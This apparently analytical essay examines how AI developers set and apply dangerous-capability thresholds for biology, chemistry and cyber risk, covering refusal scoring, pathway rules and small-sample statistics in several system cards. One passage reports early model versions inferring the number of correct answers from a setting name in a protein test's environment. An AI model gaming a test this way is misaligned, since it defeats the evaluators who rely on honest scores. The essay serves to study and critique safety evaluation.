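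One of these results depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. On the 60 questions about practical knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly and declined to answer 16 fully. OpenAI counts those 16 as successes to get a cautious upper limit, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, leaves refusals out of its scores. That approach would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. Counting refusals as failures would have given 38 out of 60, or 63%, well below the threshold.

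Four other tests address the Critical level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, with the closest result at 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI concluded from this that the model isn't Critical. An evaluator using the any-pathway rule would clear a suite in the same way, but OpenAI doesn't commit to a Critical rating if a single score crosses its threshold.

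The same card describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, so clearing Astra also requires assuming that the elicitation was good enough. OpenAI used a version trained not to refuse, which makes this assumption more plausible but doesn't show how much the scores would have risen with further work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate sections for evaluations used to assess a capability level and for "additional informational assessments". Trial planners similarly distinguish primary endpoints from exploratory ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of several exploratory tests, including a test of simulated laboratory automation for which OpenAI has no threshold yet. Exploratory tests help develop better measures, but a test without a threshold can't trigger a rule, so an any-pathway rule would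 cover only part of what OpenAI measures.

The final ratings are separate for each type of risk, so a low rating on one doesn't offset a high rating on another. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) that both GPT-6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra is High in AI self-improvement.

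### Ten targets out of ten

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic's compliance framework for California's AI law and the EU's Code of Practice has corresponding tiers, so the wording also matters for the company's legal compliance.

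Each automated test relevant to CB-1 has its own benchmark. For two long planning tasks, the benchmark is a score above 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. For a set of virology questions, the benchmark is matching the experts' average of 22%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

The benchmark for a test of evading safety screening is much stricter. The test has ten targets, each with five criteria. To reach even "low concern", a model must meet all five criteria on all ten targets with at least one method. "High concern" requires the same with every method. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each target would reach "low concern" only 35% of the time in a single pass.

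Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria on one target. Under an any-pathway rule, that would count as danger if the test measures a real ability. Anthropic doubts that it does, because the automatic grader may accept designs that wouldn't work and reject others that might. The company plans to drop the test. If a grader accepted 5% of worthless answers, a model with no ability would have a 40% chance of at least one "success" on ten targets, which would be enough to count as danger under the any-pathway rule.

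The strict benchmark also did not change which safeguards Anthropic applied. Anthropic concluded from all its evidence that the model may have crossed CB-1, and it applied the safeguards for that level.

SecureBio handled a similar result differently when it tested GPT-6 Astra. On SecureBio's screening test, a version of Astra without biological safeguards gave the first answer ever to receive full credit. SecureBio's experts then reviewed the answer and found possible problems with efficiency and reliability, so its practical value was uncertain. Checking a single success by hand seems better than ignoring it because nine others are missing or counting it automatically.

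Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an explicit either/or rule. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. A model that could replace only 90% of them wouldn't meet the first condition but would probably meet the second. To clear Mythos 5.1, Anthropic argued separately that each condition was unmet. It relied on staff members' experience with the model and on internal measures that showed AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

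### Clearing a model that passed the benchmarks

For CB-2, Anthropic ran two automated tests of biological prediction and design, in which Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts at each version of a task. One test has two benchmarks, the 75th percentile and the best of the scores from 57 skilled human participants. Mythos 5.1's average passed the lower benchmark. One of its eight attempts also beat the best human at prediction, but the benchmark applies to the average. Mythos 5.1 also passed the other test's only benchmark.

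Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model doesn't cross CB-2. It considers these abilities necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold. Its panels of experts and non-experts found that the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published research and made laboratory plans that ignored practical limits. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses prevent the model from substituting for a leading specialist, and reported that better prompting only partly fixed them.

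One missing step is enough to rule out a pathway, but Anthropic named only some of the missing steps in advance. It had already cited weak ideas and poor strategic judgment when it cleared the previous model, Mythos 5. It added the other two weaknesses after testing Mythos 5.1. A developer that can keep adding disqualifying weaknesses will probably always find one.

It's also unclear how much the model's weaknesses would hold back a well-resourced team. Anthropic found that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors, and a well-resourced team may well include such users. In one exercise, five biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an AI expert and used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and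 the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are far too few to show that the groups were equivalent, but the result isn't reassuring.

Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to cross CB-2, but one of their three main criticisms was that the verdict depends heavily on a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemistry. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it the lowest possible score. None gave the top score, which means help on a par with a world-leading expert. If the three were a random sample, up to 63% of such experts could give the top score (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound).

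The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in the test with human participants. The model had a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the public price, and a two-hour limit on tool use. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. In a second version of the test, Anthropic gave the model twice as many tokens, 24 hours and reports from eight earlier attempts by another model, and its results improved on every measure. That supports the criticism, although the improvement may have come from the reports rather than the extra tokens and time.

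Finally, the reviewers objected that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any independent assessment of its chemical and biological risk claims, although it had given outsiders access to assess other risks. OpenAI commissioned one for its November model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access three weeks before release, including to a version without biological safeguards, and found mixed changes rather than a clear jump in ability. They also found that an early version, tested with its external filters off, rarely refused requests on their screening test. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request on that test.

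### What small samples can exclude

Eight failures in eight pass-or-fail attempts exclude only success rates above about 31% at the 5% level. Anthropic's two CB-2 tests use graded scores, so this limit doesn't apply to them directly. Eight graded scores can give a useful estimate of an average, but they provide much less information about the best result an attacker could get. If someone makes 100 more attempts with the same method, each of the 108 attempts is equally likely to be the best. That person has a 93% chance of beating the best of the first eight, though perhaps only slightly.

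Tests also differ in how they combine attempts and tasks. The table includes SRE-Bench, in which OpenAI's models must work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

| Test | Within an attempt | Across attempts or methods | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Partial credit for progress | Pools the progress from five attempts | Average over 41 flaws |
| SRE-Bench | All six objectives required | Best of four attempts | Share of 262 challenges solved |
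| Anthropic's design test | Graded score | Average of eight attempts | One task |
| Anthropic's screening test | All five criteria required | One successful method is enough | All ten targets required for "low concern" |

These choices can change the apparent danger considerably. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The nine out of ten is more relevant if an attacker can easily retry, while the average is more relevant if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

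Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test for the absence of a capability to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to rule out the capability at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. In the Google Gemini report mentioned earlier, some challenges had only five attempts, and five independent failures leave open success rates of up to 45%.

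A negative conclusion from an underpowered evaluation can still be true. A model that makes no progress on a task after five attempts may be unable to do it, and experts who read its logs may have good reasons to think so. But the conclusion then depends on those reasons, so the developer should state them instead of relying on the score.

### Google's minimal set of capabilities

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to describing pathways. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each "Critical Capability Level" as the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need. As with a minimal cut set in a fault tree, this implies that each path requires all of its capabilities (an AND), but whether completing any one path is enough to reach the level (an OR) depends on how the company turns several paths into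 one level. The level could be too easy to reach if it includes only the capabilities that every path needs. If it combines the needs of different paths, a model could complete one path without reaching the level.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the company kept these levels when it updated the framework in April 2026. The company also uses lower alert thresholds, which let a developer respond to early signs of danger without declaring the whole capability present. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes a model that reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

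### Judgment or fixed rules

The main argument for judgment is that the tests aren't good enough to follow mechanically. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that finding errors planted in published laboratory protocols isn't direct evidence that a model can help someone fix a failed experiment. One of OpenAI's four tests for the High level is almost exactly this kind of error-finding task. A developer who treated each such proxy as a complete pathway would raise many false alarms.

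Tests can also break in ways that no rule covers. In a protein test that OpenAI has retired, some early versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. Their scores would still have counted under a fixed rule.

Replacing the tests with a numerical limit on risk is also difficult. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that such a limit would measure risk directly, but that developers could not apply it reliably because estimates of future risk are too complex and uncertain.

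Judgment can also make a developer more cautious. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Anthropic had not decided that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 cross CB-2, but it restricted access to advanced biology research on both models, partly because short tests may miss dangers that come from general improvements in ability.

Anthropic's policy now leaves more room for judgments of degree. Its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview was the company's first under the third version of the policy. The card rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic still gives yes-or-no verdicts on thresholds, but it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed one if the right safeguards are already in place.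 That makes sense for CB-1, where the answer would change little, but it is less helpful when the verdict determines whether the developer needs new safeguards.

The first objection to relying on judgment is that nobody can calculate how often a panel of experts would clear a dangerous model. The second is that a verdict can stay the same while the evidence for it weakens. Anthropic cleared Mythos 5 on CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also cleared Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. A fixed rule would have to specify in advance how much doubt is enough to change the verdict.

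Developers can also change the tests. OpenAI retired two of its three older tests for Critical biology and added three new ones, with preliminary thresholds based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It had started replacing the old tests before it tested Astra, and it published Astra's low scores on the retired tests one last time, so there is no sign that it hid a success. But a developer under commercial pressure could drop a test that its model passes, or set a threshold just above its model's score, and outsiders would struggle to detect this.

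A developer can avoid some of these problems without giving up expert judgment. Before testing, it could publish which weaknesses in a model would justify clearing it, how much doubt would rule that out, and which results would require a written explanation, such as one complete success out of ten. Experts could still decide that the test was faulty or that a necessary step was missing, but they would have to defend that decision against a standard set before anyone saw the results.
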